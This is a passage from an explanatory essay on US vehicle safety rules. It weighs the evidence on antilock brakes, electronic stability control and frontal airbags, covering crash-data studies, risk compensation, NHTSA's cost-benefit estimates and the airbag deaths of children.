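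In July 1996 NHTSA deferred its decision indefinitely. It explained that ABS seemed to reduce some kinds of crash and increase others, and that most vehicles would have it even without a requirement. The share of new cars with ABS had risen from 6.5% in 1989 to 55.5% in 1994. The agency had also estimated that equipping the remaining vehicles would cost $1.04 billion a year, and now thought the cost could reach $1.75 billion if fewer manufacturers than expected fitted ABS voluntarily.

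In 1996 NHTSA could not show that ABS reduced total harm, or that too few people would buy it without a law. Its forecast for the market now looks a little optimistic. It had projected that 85% of 1999 cars would have ABS as standard, but acknowledged that the figure might be 70%. Between 1999 and 2003 several manufacturers changed ABS from standard to optional, and about 40% of new cars in the 2005 model year still lacked it.

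NHTSA made the opposite decision for heavy trucks, having issued a rule in March 1995 that required ABS on medium and heavy vehicles. It insisted that the two decisions were consistent, because an articulated truck can jackknife, its weight varies enormously with its load, and it endangers other people far more if it goes out of control. According to Safety+Health's *NHTSA seeking comment on ABS report*, the agency later estimated that ABS on the tractor unit reduced crashes of tractor-trailers by 3%. That is a much smaller benefit than the agency's original confidence would suggest, although preventing a truck crash is worth more than preventing an average car crash.

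### Deaths moved from one kind of crash to another

By 2009, Kahane and Dang had enough new data to estimate the long-term effect of ABS with about ten times as many cases as NHTSA had in 1994. They took 38,251 cases from fatal crashes between 1995 and 2007, involving 60 car models that had switched between mostly lacking ABS and mostly having it. For each model, they compared cars built in the two years before the switch with cars built in the two years after.

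They then split the crashes into two groups. The response group contained crashes that ABS might prevent or cause, such as running off the road or hitting a pedestrian. The control group contained crashes that ABS should hardly affect, such as being hit while parked or rear-ended while moving. If ABS has no effect, the ratio of response crashes to control crashes should be the same with and without it. The control crashes are used to estimate how much cars with and without ABS were on the road, which is otherwise hard to know.

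The group of cars that mostly lacked ABS had 4,784 run-off-road crashes and 5,467 control crashes, a ratio of 0.875. The group mostly equipped with it had 5,435 and 5,808, a ratio of 0.936, which is 7% higher. But 7% of the first group had ABS and 12% of the second didn't, and adjusting for that gives an increase of 9% for a car with ABS compared with a car without.

(These counts include a correction for airbags. Many models received airbags at about the same time as ABS. An airbag can turn a fatal crash into one that everyone survives, and the crash then disappears from the database of fatal crashes. Without the correction, ABS would get the credit.)

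Applying the same method to a wider sample of police-reported crashes gives estimates for crashes of every severity. The table shows the changes that Kahane and Dang associate with four-wheel ABS. Light trucks include pickups, SUVs and vans.

| Type of crash | Fatal: cars | Fatal: light trucks | All severities: cars | All severities: light trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | −1% | +1% | −6% | −8% |
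| Vehicle ran off the road | +9% | +6% | +1% | −11% |
| Vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or animal | −13% | −14% | +8% | +42% |
| Driver at fault in hitting another vehicle | −4% | +1% | −17% | −20% |

The overall effect on fatal crashes is so close to zero that it could easily be chance. For cars, the 90% confidence range runs from a 4% reduction to a 2% increase. But the 9% rise and the 13% fall are both too large to dismiss in that way. If we apply the percentages to the fatal crashes of the cars without ABS, we get about 430 more crashes in which a car runs off the road. Against that, there are about 220 fewer collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and animals, and about 245 fewer crashes in which the driver is at fault for hitting another vehicle. (The 245 is shaky, because the 4% fall behind it is not statistically significant.)

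A car that leaves the road mostly endangers the people inside it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's 1996 study found that vehicles with ABS were more likely to be in crashes that killed their own occupants and less likely to be in crashes that killed anyone else. Peltzman's theory predicts the reverse for seat belts, with drivers becoming safer at the expense of pedestrians. The difference matters for a mandate because people who choose ABS bring the extra danger on themselves and their passengers, whereas a law would have imposed it on buyers who didn't want ABS, partly for the benefit of people outside the car. It would also have left the total number of deaths about the same.

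The increase was largest where ABS is most likely to operate. On wet, snowy or icy roads, fatal run-off-road crashes rose by 34%, and fatal side impacts with fixed objects rose by 85%. Some General Motors models gained ABS in the early 1990s and lost it after 2000. They apparently ran off the road more often after gaining ABS and less often after losing it. This is evidence against the explanation that the models that received ABS had become sportier at the same time or were simply newer.

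The benefit to pedestrians is harder to understand. It appears on dry roads but not on wet ones, where ABS should help most. Light trucks with only rear-wheel ABS also had 15% fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and animals, even though that system lengthens stops on most surfaces and does not let the driver steer during hard braking. Kahane and Dang speculate that drivers who are used to ABS brake more decisively when somebody steps out. But the same habit should also prevent collisions with other vehicles, and rear-wheel ABS had almost no effect on those. Most of the less serious crashes of this type involve animals, and the increases in them are hard to interpret.

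### The case from nonfatal crashes

The clearest benefit of ABS is in nonfatal crashes. On wet, snowy or icy roads, drivers of cars with ABS were about 37% less likely to be at fault in a collision with another vehicle, and the reduction was nearly as large for light trucks. Kahane and Dang therefore asked whether ABS would be worth its price even if it saved no lives.

Crashes that caused only property damage or minor injuries cost the US $114 billion in 2000, or $133 billion in 2006 prices. ABS reduces crashes by about 7% on average across cars and light trucks, which would save $9.3 billion. But the buyer pays for ABS at the start and the savings come over the life of the vehicle, so their present value is lower, between $6.0 billion and $7.6 billion depending on the discount rate. Fitting ABS to all 17 million vehicles sold in a year, at $382 each, would cost $6.5 billion.

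So ABS roughly pays for itself. Kahane and Dang call the estimate informal, and it leaves out the cost of repairs and extra fuel. But it also assumes that ABS prevents only minor injuries, although crashes that injured someone fell by about as much as crashes in general. If ABS also prevents some serious injuries, it is worth more than they estimated.

One of the studies in NHTSA's 1996 notice reported fewer crashes overall among vehicles with ABS and no measurable difference in fatal crashes, the same pattern that Kahane and Dang later found. The agency attributed the result to the study's choice of vehicles. In hindsight, deferring the requirement probably led to few if any additional deaths, but it may have led to many more dented cars and minor injuries for people whose vehicles came without ABS.

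### Did drivers take more risks?

Hedlund's factors suggest that drivers would compensate for ABS, since they can feel it working and can use it to get somewhere sooner. The most famous test took place in Munich in the early 1980s. To test Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, researchers persuaded a taxi company to assign its drivers at random to cars with and without ABS. Random assignment is valuable here because it stops careful drivers from choosing the safer car.

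Leonard Evans reports in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* that the two groups of drivers had the same overall crash rate but different types of crash. The crashes that ABS seemed to cause were less severe than the ones it prevented, so Evans concludes that total harm fell. The equal crash rate seems to fit Wilde's prediction, but if harm fell, drivers compensated only partially at most. They may not have compensated at all, because misuse of ABS could also have produced an equal crash rate. The faster driving that researchers observed among the Munich drivers who had ABS is stronger evidence of compensation.

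A Norwegian study looked at driving behaviour instead of crashes. Researchers filmed 213 taxis on the way to Oslo airport and asked the drivers about themselves and their cars when they arrived. Taxis with ABS followed the vehicle in front more closely than taxis without it. They did not go faster, but dense traffic may have prevented it. The researchers did not assign drivers to cars, so some other difference between the two groups may explain part of the gap. They thought this was true of the differences they found in lane changes and seat-belt use.

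On a test track, people who had practised with ABS on a wet surface chose to drive slightly faster. Issues in Science and Technology reports that their emergency stopping distance was no shorter than with ordinary brakes, so in that experiment the extra speed cancelled the improvement in braking.

Evans, who worked for General Motors, reached a similar view after informally asking a few hundred people. Many were confident that they sometimes drove faster because they had ABS, and none was confident of ever driving slower because of it. If drivers in general behave this way, ABS must raise their average speed, though perhaps by very little. In Oregon, owners of certain models with ABS had 18% more speeding convictions, relative to other offences, than owners of the same models without it. Evans warns against relying heavily on this difference. The cars with ABS were a year newer, which could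 affect how people drove them, and some of the drivers may have been in a different car when the police stopped them.

Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) make the most ambitious claim for compensation in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*. They surveyed 1,307 drivers in Washington State and matched them to official accident records for 1992 to 1996. During those years, 270 of them switched to a car with ABS. Because ABS buyers may differ from other drivers, the researchers jointly modelled who acquired the device and who had an accident. Neither ABS nor airbags had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. The researchers concluded that drivers were giving up the extra safety to make quicker trips.

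That conclusion goes well beyond the data. They had no measurements of speed or following distance, and left driving behaviour out of the model they estimated. They inferred their conclusion from the gap between what engineers had promised and what the accident records showed. The estimates are also very imprecise: the coefficient for the effect of ABS on collisions is 0.088, with a standard error of 0.271. At the accident rate in their sample, a 6% fall in collisions, which Kahane and Dang found with far more data, would correspond to a coefficient of about −0.04. The study had no realistic chance of detecting an effect that small, and even less chance of detecting one on injuries, since only 16 of the accidents caused an evident injury or worse.

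Two other points in the paper are more convincing. Winston and colleagues found that people who seemed cautious were more likely than others to acquire ABS and airbags. If so, voluntary buyers are a poor guide to the effects of a mandate, as with seat belts. They also argue that quicker trips benefit drivers even if safety doesn't improve. Evans makes the same point about people who say they would have stayed home without ABS.

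### The evidence against compensation

NHTSA studied whether drivers with ABS go faster on ordinary roads. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, set up a laser speed gun and a video camera at four sites in Ohio, and used licence plates to find out which cars had ABS. Drivers with ABS had a slightly higher average speed at every site, but none of the differences was statistically significant, whether the road was wet or dry.

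Mazzae and colleagues concluded that people were not adapting their driving to ABS in the real world. That seems too strong, because they measured only speed, in daylight, and the Oslo taxis differed in following distance. Evans points out that a speed increase of about 1% would matter for safety but be extremely difficult to observe in traffic. Still, the Mazzae study makes it unlikely that drivers with ABS were going much faster.

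The crash records give another reason for doubt. ABS operates much less often on dry roads, so a driver who goes faster because of it runs an extra risk there and gets little protection in return. Large compensation should therefore show up clearly in dry-road crashes. In Kahane and Dang's data, ABS reduced fatal crashes on dry roads by 1% overall. Fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and animals fell by 15%, while fatal crashes in which a car ran off the road rose by 4%, possibly by chance. These results don't fit a general increase in recklessness, though drivers might still compensate mainly when the road is slippery and they are thinking about their brakes.

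### Drivers who didn't know how to use it

Drivers had learned to pump ordinary brakes on slippery roads, but pumping defeats ABS, which needs steady pressure. ABS can also make a grinding noise and shake the pedal, which feels like a fault. Issues in Science and Technology describes one of the first accidents involving ABS, in which a police officer in a high-speed chase felt the vibration and took his foot off the brake.

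A national telephone survey for NHTSA found that most drivers had heard of ABS, but many didn't know what it did or whether their own car had it. Owners of cars with ABS were also confused, and in many situations they expected more of it than other drivers did. From 1995, the government, carmakers and insurers ran a campaign teaching drivers to "stomp, stay, and steer." They also warned drivers that having ABS was no reason to follow other cars more closely or take bends faster.

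If ignorance was the problem, the harm should have shrunk as people learned, and it did. The increase in fatal crashes in which a car ran off the road fell from 28% in the early data to 9% in the later data. Improvements to the device probably don't explain the change, because the newest cars did no better than older ones over the later period. Around 2000, three studies found that the increase was no longer statistically significant, and safety experts largely concluded that the problem had gone away. The effect had become smaller, but the studies missed it mainly because each had only two or three years of data, which made their samples too small to detect it.

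David Harless and George Hoffer found that the early increase was almost entirely among drivers who had been drinking, and suggested that these drivers might be especially bad at using an unfamiliar brake. Kahane and Dang reproduced this finding when they analysed drinkers and sober drivers separately. ABS was associated with a 54% increase for drinkers and a 1% reduction for sober drivers. But the result depended on a control group of drinking drivers that contained only 272 crashes without ABS and 205 with it. Taken literally, those numbers would mean that people drank much less once they had ABS. When Kahane and Dang used a larger control group and looked only at slippery roads, the increase was 26% for drinkers and 23% for sober drivers.

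TRL, a British transport research laboratory, found more accidents among older men and women who drove cars with ABS, and concluded that the design kept many people from benefiting even when they understood it. It suggested that younger men may be better able to press the brake pedal hard enough.

### Skids that ABS cannot stop

The problem may be how drivers steer. Without ABS, a frightened driver who brakes hard and turns the wheel sharply slides straight ahead, because the front wheels have locked. With ABS the car turns, and may miss the obstacle but leave the road. NHTSA tested this on ordinary drivers in a simulator and on wet and dry test tracks. Some did steer too sharply, but few of them left the road as a result, and ABS reduced crashes on the wet track.

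Evans found a different side effect in data from five states. On wet roads, cars with ABS were 32% less likely to hit the vehicle ahead but 30% more likely to be hit from behind, perhaps because they stopped sooner than the driver behind expected. This increase would make ABS look slightly better than it is in Kahane and Dang's analysis of fatal crashes, because their control group includes cars hit from behind.

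The explanation that best fits the type of crash is that ABS solves only part of the problem. It acts only when the driver is braking, and it can't correct a skid caused by taking a bend too fast. The largest increase for cars was in crashes where the side of the car hit a fixed object, so the car was probably travelling sideways. Hard braking on a wet road uses up most of a tyre's grip, and even moderate steering can then start a spin. Kahane and Dang suggest that this may account for some of the increase. It doesn't obviously account for all of it, since a car without ABS can also spin.

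Kahane and Dang say the cause is unknown, and none of the research since the 1990s has settled it. This makes it hard to choose a remedy. Lessons would help if drivers are pumping the pedal, but would do little if they are following too closely because they trust their brakes, and nothing if the cause is a limit of the device. US regulators eventually dealt with the problem without explaining it, by requiring electronic stability control, which can stop a spin by braking individual wheels. That requirement also brought ABS into every new car.

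## Electronic stability control: the requirement that cut deaths

In April 2007, almost eleven years after putting off a decision on antilock brakes (ABS), NHTSA required electronic stability control (ESC) in new cars and light trucks. ESC uses the same brakes as ABS but works even when the driver isn't braking, so it can stop skids that ABS can't. NHTSA thought ESC might save more lives than any device since the seat belt. Later crash studies mostly support a large benefit, but two researchers who looked at national death rates think others have overestimated it.

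### How ESC stops a skid

A car going round a bend rotates at a rate that depends on its speed and the tightness of the bend. A car that takes ten seconds to drive halfway round a circle, for example, rotates 18 degrees a second. According to NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2007), ESC calculates how fast the car should be rotating from its speed, its sideways acceleration and the angle of the steering wheel, then compares the result with the actual rotation measured by a sensor. If the two differ, the car is starting to skid, even if the driver can't feel it yet.

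ESC then brakes a single wheel. Suppose a driver takes a left-hand bend too fast and the back of the car slides outwards, so that the car is about to spin. ESC briefly brakes the right front wheel, which pulls the nose back to the right. If the front slides instead, the car keeps going straight, and ESC brakes the left rear wheel to pull the nose to the left. Most systems also reduce engine power. This happens so quickly and smoothly that the driver usually doesn't notice.

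Most drivers have only learned how a car behaves far below the limit of its grip, where it turns in proportion to the steering wheel. Near the limit it responds differently, and their usual steering can make a skid worse. A professional might recover by briefly steering the other way, but a frightened ordinary driver probably won't. With ESC, drivers usually only need to steer where they want to go.

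ESC has known failures too. It cannot create grip, so a car going much too fast for a bend will still leave the road, though without spinning. It also does nothing for a driver who drifts off the road while drowsy or distracted. But these drivers are mostly no worse off than they would be without ESC.

The University of Iowa tested ESC with 120 ordinary drivers in a simulator. Each faced three emergencies: a vehicle pulling out at a junction, a bend that tightened unexpectedly and a gust of wind. Drivers lost control in 6 of 180 cases with ESC and 50 of 180 without it. In a second experiment, on a wet road, drivers lost control 2% of the time with ESC and 38% without it. The number of crashes in the second experiment did not differ significantly between drivers with and without ESC, so keeping control did not always mean avoiding a collision.

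### What NHTSA knew in 2007

More than 10,000 Americans a year were dying in vehicles that rolled over, usually after the driver lost control and left the road. In 2005 Congress ordered a rule to reduce rollovers, with a deadline of April 2009. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007) estimated that electronic stability control (ESC) would cut single-vehicle crashes by 34% for cars and 59% for SUVs, and would save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every light vehicle on the road had it.

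The range is wide because the data were limited. Most of the cars in NHTSA's sample were luxury models from Mercedes-Benz, BMW and General Motors. The light trucks were mainly SUVs, with hardly any evidence on pickups or minivans. For its low estimate, NHTSA therefore assumed that ESC would help light trucks no more than cars and would prevent no deaths in crashes between vehicles. Carmakers still worried that the estimates were "overly optimistic". NHTSA replied that studies in Europe and Japan had found similar effects.

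Carmakers had already put ESC in 29% of vehicles for the 2006 model year and planned to reach 71% by 2011. NHTSA credited the rule only with the increase from 71% to 100%, which it expected to save 1,547 to 2,534 lives a year. That estimate could be too low, because carmakers made those plans after Congress had ordered a rule. It could also be too high, because the share might have kept rising after 2011 without a rule, in which case the rule would only have brought the benefit forward.

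ESC cost $111 per vehicle, plus $368 if the vehicle also needed ABS. Because most vehicles would already have one or both, NHTSA put the average extra cost at $58 and the total at $985 million a year. Valuing each life saved at $3.75 million, it estimated an annual net benefit of $5.6 billion to $11.4 billion.

NHTSA also had to explain why buyers and carmakers wouldn't achieve this by themselves. It conceded that "to a certain extent the market for ESC is working", but suggested that buyers might not pay for benefits to other people, such as motorists they would otherwise hit or people delayed by a crash. This argument is much weaker than NHTSA's very good case that ESC reduced harm. By its own figures, at least 83% of the lives it expected the rule to save were in single-vehicle crashes, where the people at risk are mostly the driver and passengers. NHTSA added that the law required it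 to issue a rule anyway.

### The phase-in

The rule gave large carmakers four years to comply. They had to install ESC in 55% of their vehicles built from September 2008, 75% from September 2009, 95% from September 2010, and all from 1 September 2011. Carmakers that got ahead of the schedule could carry the credit forward. Small manufacturers were exempt until the final date, and companies that finish or modify other firms' vehicles had another year.

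According to NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011–2015* (2017), 69% of light trucks but only 25% of cars had ESC in the 2008 model year, the last before the phase-in. By 2011, 94% of light trucks and 92% of cars had it. These figures can't show what carmakers would have done without the rule, but they suggest that it mattered most for cars. NHTSA had considered requiring ESC only in light trucks, and calculated that including cars would save another 956 lives a year.

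To pass the test, a car travelling at 50 mph must stop rotating almost completely within 1.75 seconds of a sharp turn of the steering wheel one way and then the other. It must also move at least six feet sideways early in the manoeuvre (less for heavy vehicles). The second condition stops carmakers from achieving stability by making the car slow to respond when a driver swerves.

NHTSA had no practical test for skids in which a car ploughs straight on instead of turning, and thought that developing one would take several years. It required the equipment needed to correct those skids without waiting for one. It also let carmakers include an off switch, for example for a car stuck in sand, as long as ESC came back on the next time the driver started the car.

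### How the forecast compares with later results

Researchers have mostly studied ESC the way Kahane and Dang studied ABS, by comparing crashes of the same models before and after they got it, relative to control crashes. In *Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control*, Kahane (2014) counted 353 fatal rollovers and 1,437 control crashes for cars without ESC, a ratio of 0.246. Cars with ESC had 98 fatal rollovers and 986 control crashes, a ratio of 0.099. From this drop in the ratio, Kahane estimates that ESC prevents 60% of fatal rollovers in cars.

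The table compares the reductions in fatal crashes that NHTSA used in 2007 with Kahane's estimates and those in Sivinski's *Crash Prevention Effectiveness of Light-Vehicle Electronic Stability Control* (2011). Single-vehicle crashes include rollovers but exclude collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and animals.

| Type of fatal crash | Vehicle | NHTSA, 2007 | Sivinski, 2011 | Kahane, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
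| Single-vehicle | Cars | 35% | 50% | 38% |
| Single-vehicle | Light trucks | 67% | 55% | 56% |
| Rollover | Cars | 69% | 56% | 60% |
| Rollover | Light trucks | 88% | 74% | 74% |
| Driver at fault in hitting another vehicle | Cars | 19% (not significant) | 18% (not significant) | 16% |
| Driver at fault in hitting another vehicle | Light trucks | 38% | 21% | 16% |

(Sivinski's summary gives the two single-vehicle figures the wrong way round. The table uses the detailed results.)

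The carmakers were partly right, since the early estimates for light trucks were too high. But NHTSA's low forecast had allowed for this by using the figures for cars, and Kahane's results for light trucks fall between its low and high assumptions. NHTSA was too cautious about cars in crashes between vehicles. It counted no benefit because the estimated 19% reduction was not statistically significant, but Kahane later found a significant reduction of 16%.

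NHTSA estimates that ESC saved 7,024 lives from 2011 to 2015, with the yearly figure rising from 896 to 1,949. It calculated these numbers from Kahane's percentages, so they are not independent evidence that ESC works. In 2015, for example, 1,411 people died in single-vehicle crashes of cars with ESC as standard. If ESC prevents 37.8% of such deaths, those 1,411 are the 62.2% it did not prevent, and another 857 people would have died without it. The total also includes lives saved in vehicles that would have had ESC without the rule.

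The forecast of 5,300 to 9,600 lives saved a year was for a time when every vehicle had ESC. By 2014, about 46% of registered vehicles had it. Using that share to scale the 2015 figure up to all vehicles gives roughly 4,200 lives a year, which is below the forecast. However, NHTSA's count excludes all models on which ESC was optional, as well as crashes between vehicles. There were also fewer road deaths to prevent by then.

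Webb (2025), in *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control*, studied crashes of all severities from 2013 to 2015. After adjusting for speed and vehicle type, Webb found that ESC reduced the risk of a single-vehicle crash that began with a rollover by 47.7%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 16.1% to 67.3%, and Webb had to exclude about half the vehicles because their speed was not recorded. The report also states that such a crash is "51.6 percent less likely" with ESC, but this misreads an odds ratio of 0.516, which means the odds are 48.4% lower.

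### Problems with comparing a model to itself

Comparing the same model before and after it got ESC avoids some errors. If ESC is optional, careful drivers may be the ones who pay for it, but if it is standard, everyone who buys the model gets it. Such differences affected the results in *Effectiveness of electronic stability control on single-vehicle accidents* (Lyckegaard, Hels and Bernhoft, 2015), which compared cars with and without ESC in Denmark. Cars with ESC had 60% lower odds of a single-vehicle injury crash, but the reduction fell to 31% after adjusting for differences in the drivers, cars and surroundings.

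But a model can change in other ways at the same time. Researchers shortened or dropped comparisons when a carmaker redesigned a vehicle, and Kahane left out rollovers of models that got ESC together with airbags designed for rollovers. Sivinski also repeated the analysis on two periods before any of the vehicles had ESC. This should have shown no effect if nothing else was changing, but several light trucks showed a significant improvement. Some of ESC's apparent benefit may therefore come from other changes that made trucks more stable, though Sivinski could not tell how much.

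af Wåhlberg and Dorn (2024), in *Meta-analysis of the safety effect of electronic stability control*, criticise the use of control crashes. If drivers with ESC became careless or braked more sharply, other vehicles might run into them more often. That would increase the number of control crashes and make ESC look better than it is. This is a fair concern, since Evans found 30% more rear impacts with ABS on wet roads. But to produce Kahane's 38% reduction for cars without preventing any single-vehicle crashes, ESC would have to make control crashes 61% more common.

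The Finnish study *Crash risk of ESC-fitted passenger cars* (Koisaari, Kari and colleagues, 2019) calculated how often drivers caused crashes per kilometre, rather than using control crashes for comparison. In cars with ESC, single-vehicle injury crashes were 62% less frequent and injury crashes between vehicles were 42% less frequent. The second figure seems too large for ESC alone to explain, and differences between the cars or their drivers may account for part of it.

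### The missing fall in national deaths

If ESC is as effective as these studies suggest, national death rates should reflect it. *The effects of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) on fatal crash rates* (af Wåhlberg and Dorn, 2023) compared US trends from 1991 to 2021 with those implied by earlier estimates. Deaths in the relevant kinds of crash were generally falling before ESC arrived and fell more slowly afterwards. The study found that the effect on rollovers was at most two thirds as large as earlier estimates, and it detected no effect on single-vehicle crashes.

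By NHTSA's figures, ESC should have cut deaths in the relevant kind of single-vehicle crash by about 17% in 2015. About 9,800 people died in such crashes that year, and NHTSA credited ESC with saving another 1,949. Other changes over more than a decade could hide a fall of that size. But the data run to 2021, when more vehicles had ESC and the effect should have been larger, so the result is hard to dismiss.

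But this method has the same weakness as Peltzman's study of the 1960s safety rules, because it depends on guessing what would have happened otherwise. It also seems unlikely that a device that so clearly prevents loss of control in a simulator would have no effect on single-vehicle crashes. ESC probably saves many lives, but fewer than the highest percentages suggest.

### The combined effect of ABS and ESC

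ESC needs the hardware of ABS, which by itself was associated with 9% more fatal crashes in which a car ran off the road. NHTSA estimated in 2007 that ESC reduced such crashes by 36%. In that research, the cars being compared generally had ABS both before and after they got ESC, so the 36% is the effect of adding ESC to ABS and we can multiply the two:

1 − (1.09 × 0.64) = 0.30

If cars with neither system had 100 of these crashes, cars with ABS alone would have 109 and cars with both would have about 70, a reduction of about 30%. This figure depends on the estimate for ESC. Kahane's estimate of a 31% reduction, which covers the slightly different category of single-vehicle crashes other than rollovers, would make the combined reduction 25%.

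### Do drivers compensate for ESC?

ESC should provoke less risk compensation than ABS because drivers can feel ABS working but usually don't notice ESC. ESC also offers little benefit in ordinary driving, since it acts only when the car is starting to slide. But some drivers know about it, and the rule allows carmakers to flash a light when it operates. ESC could also hide a danger from drivers who don't notice it, because it can prevent the small slide on a bend that might have led them to take the bend more slowly.

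Telling drivers when ESC activates doesn't seem to help. In the second simulator experiment, drivers who heard a sound when ESC activated left the road 15% of the time, compared with 7% for those who got no signal. The difference was largest among older drivers. A warning light didn't help either, and a flashing one may have drawn drivers' eyes from the road. NHTSA required a light to show that ESC had malfunctioned, but no signal that it had activated.

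Nobody seems to have properly tested whether drivers adapt to ESC over the years. None of the studies accounts for how long each driver has had it, as af Wåhlberg and Dorn point out. The crash figures reflect any adaptation that had already happened but may miss later changes.

Pedestrian deaths are an indirect test of whether ESC makes people drive less carefully. ESC rarely prevents a car from hitting a pedestrian, because the driver usually hasn't lost control, so less careful driving should lead to more of these deaths. Sivinski found 9% more fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and animals, but this could easily have been chance. With more data, Kahane found a 4.7% increase in fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles, which was also not significant. These results don't rule out a small decrease in care. Even a real increase in deaths would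 not prove that drivers had become less careful, since Sivinski suggests that ESC might make it harder to swerve in an emergency.

Webb's study adjusts for speed, so the 47.7% reduction in rollover risk excludes any harm from driving faster with ESC. In the same model, each extra mile per hour raises that risk by about 4.5%, so as a rough estimate, drivers would have to go nearly 15 mph faster to cancel the benefit. The true threshold is probably lower, because the study includes only vehicles that crashed and doesn't measure how many more crashes the extra speed would cause.

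## Airbags: a required device that killed some passengers

Electronic stability control rarely makes anyone worse off, but frontal airbags sometimes do. By the start of 2009, airbags had saved an estimated 28,000 Americans. They had also killed 296 people, including 191 children, who would probably have survived their crashes otherwise. NHTSA knew about part of this danger before an airbag first killed a child.

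### How the law came to require airbags

In a crash, an airbag has about a twentieth of a second to inflate before the person reaches it. To fill that quickly, it has to burst out of the steering wheel or dashboard, and airbags made between 1985 and 1997 often came out at 200 mph or more. The bag is full by the time someone sitting upright reaches it, but it can hit someone within about four inches while it is still bursting out, which can fracture a child's skull.

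NHTSA first considered requiring airbags in 1969, because few Americans wore seat belts. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015) lists the risk to children among the reasons the agency postponed or cancelled the requirement several times. General Motors sold about 10,000 cars with optional airbags in the mid-1970s, then dropped the option, claiming that buyers weren't interested.

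In July 1984 NHTSA ordered carmakers to phase in automatic protection, which could be either an airbag or an automatic seat belt. At first over 90% of the cars with automatic protection had the belts. Buyers soon showed that they preferred airbags, and in 1991 Congress removed the choice. It required driver and passenger airbags in all cars built after 1 September 1997, and in light trucks a year later. By then the law had little left to do, since 90% of 1995 cars already had both airbags and every new car had them by the 1997 model year. (As with stability control, though, carmakers knew that the deadline was coming.)

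NHTSA's early forecasts were far too optimistic. In 1977 it predicted that airbags would cut the risk of death by 40%. It assumed they would save almost everyone in frontal crashes at up to 35 mph, because they protected crash-test dummies at that speed. Two of its analysts later reviewed about 800 real deaths and concluded that roughly three quarters of the victims would probably have died even with airbags, for example because they were thrown from the car or hit its side. In 1984 NHTSA lowered its forecast to as little as 20%, which was still higher than the measured reduction of about 12%.

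The danger to infants was known by 1991, the year Congress passed the law. A baby in a rear-facing seat at the front of the car has its head close to the airbag for the whole journey, and NHTSA warned parents about child seats and airbags that year. But the agency's crash test made the danger worse. Fewer than 20% of people wore belts in the early 1980s, so carmakers had to show that the airbag would protect an unbelted adult dummy in a 30 mph crash, which takes a lot of gas. The test therefore favoured adults who refused to wear a belt, partly by putting children at greater risk, and it was still in force in the mid-1990s, when most people wore belts.

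### Deaths caused and lives saved

NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009) reports that airbags had killed 29 infants in rear-facing seats, 162 other children, 92 adult drivers and 13 adult passengers. Of the drivers, 33 were women no taller than 62 inches, who tend to sit close to the wheel. Most of the children were unbelted or wrongly belted, and hard braking had often thrown them forward just before the airbag went off. But the deaths also include infants whose parents had strapped them in correctly but put the seat in the front, where it should never have been.

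NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved 28,244 people, or about 95 for each of the 296 they had killed. The ratio was much worse on the passenger side. In November 1996, when NHTSA wrote that it faced "a serious dilemma", driver airbags had saved about 1,500 people and killed 19. Passenger airbags had saved about 164 and killed 32, all but one of them children.

These numbers differ in reliability. The confirmed deaths are a minimum, because investigators can blame an airbag for a death only if the crash was otherwise fairly minor. NHTSA calculates the number of lives saved from the estimated reduction in risk, since nobody can identify the people airbags saved.

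Kahane also estimated the net effect on children, counting any whom airbags saved in severe crashes. With the original design, front-seat passengers aged 12 or under were, as a group, 22% more likely to die than they would have been with no airbag. For infants in rear-facing seats, the risk in a head-on crash was about five and a half times as high. Kahane calculates that the original airbags caused a net 188 extra child deaths from 1993 to 2012. Passengers aged 13 or over, however, were 14% less likely to die.

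### Levitt and Porter's estimate

The main US database of fatal crashes leaves out any crash in which an airbag saved the only person who would have died, but it includes every crash in which an airbag failed to save someone. This makes airbags look less effective than they are. Kahane and Dang had to allow for the same problem when they studied antilock brakes.

Levitt and Porter (1999), in *Sample Selection in the Estimation of Air Bag and Seat Belt Effectiveness*, corrected for this selection bias by using only crashes in which someone in a different vehicle died. The database includes these crashes whether or not the driver with the airbag survives, so it records both the airbag's successes and its failures. In the raw data, a person's chance of dying seems to fall from 100% when one person was involved to 26.9% when five were, but only because the database omits crashes in which nobody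 died. In the restricted data, it stays at around 7% however many people were involved.

A study of crashes from 1994 to 1997 found that airbags cut the risk of death by 16% in direct frontal crashes and by about 9% overall, while seat belts cut it by well over half. If these results hold for all crashes, airbags cost $1.6 million for each life saved, and seat belts cost about $30,000.

Levitt and Porter also criticised a common method that compares deaths in frontal crashes with deaths in other crashes. Drivers with airbags were 19% less likely to have been drinking, according to police reports, and generally had better records. Careful drivers get hit more often than they hit others, so fewer of their crashes are frontal. Under this method, that difference would look like an effect of the airbag.

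One of the two methods behind NHTSA's 12% has this weakness. The other compares drivers with the passengers beside them. In cars without airbags, 22,535 drivers and 24,168 front passengers died, a ratio of 0.932. In cars with only a driver's airbag, the numbers were 3,654 and 4,420, a ratio of 0.827, which is 11% lower. That result doesn't depend on how many crashes were frontal, and it is close to Levitt and Porter's 9%. (The survey by Winston and colleagues was too small to detect an effect of this size.)

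### Were airbags worth their cost?

Leonard Evans accepts that airbags save drivers' lives but doubts they were worth the cost. In *Airbag benefits, airbag costs* (2004), he estimated that the 257 million airbags on American roads in 2003 had cost their owners $54 billion. Unlike a seat belt, an airbag also needs replacing after it deploys. The table shows his estimates for 2003, with the purchase cost spread over ten years.

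| Airbag | Harm prevented | Replacement cost | Purchase cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | $1.60 billion | $0.46 billion | $3.00 billion |
| Passenger | $0.34 billion | $0.47 billion | $2.42 billion |

On these figures, replacing passenger airbags costs more than the harm they prevent, even if the original airbags were free.

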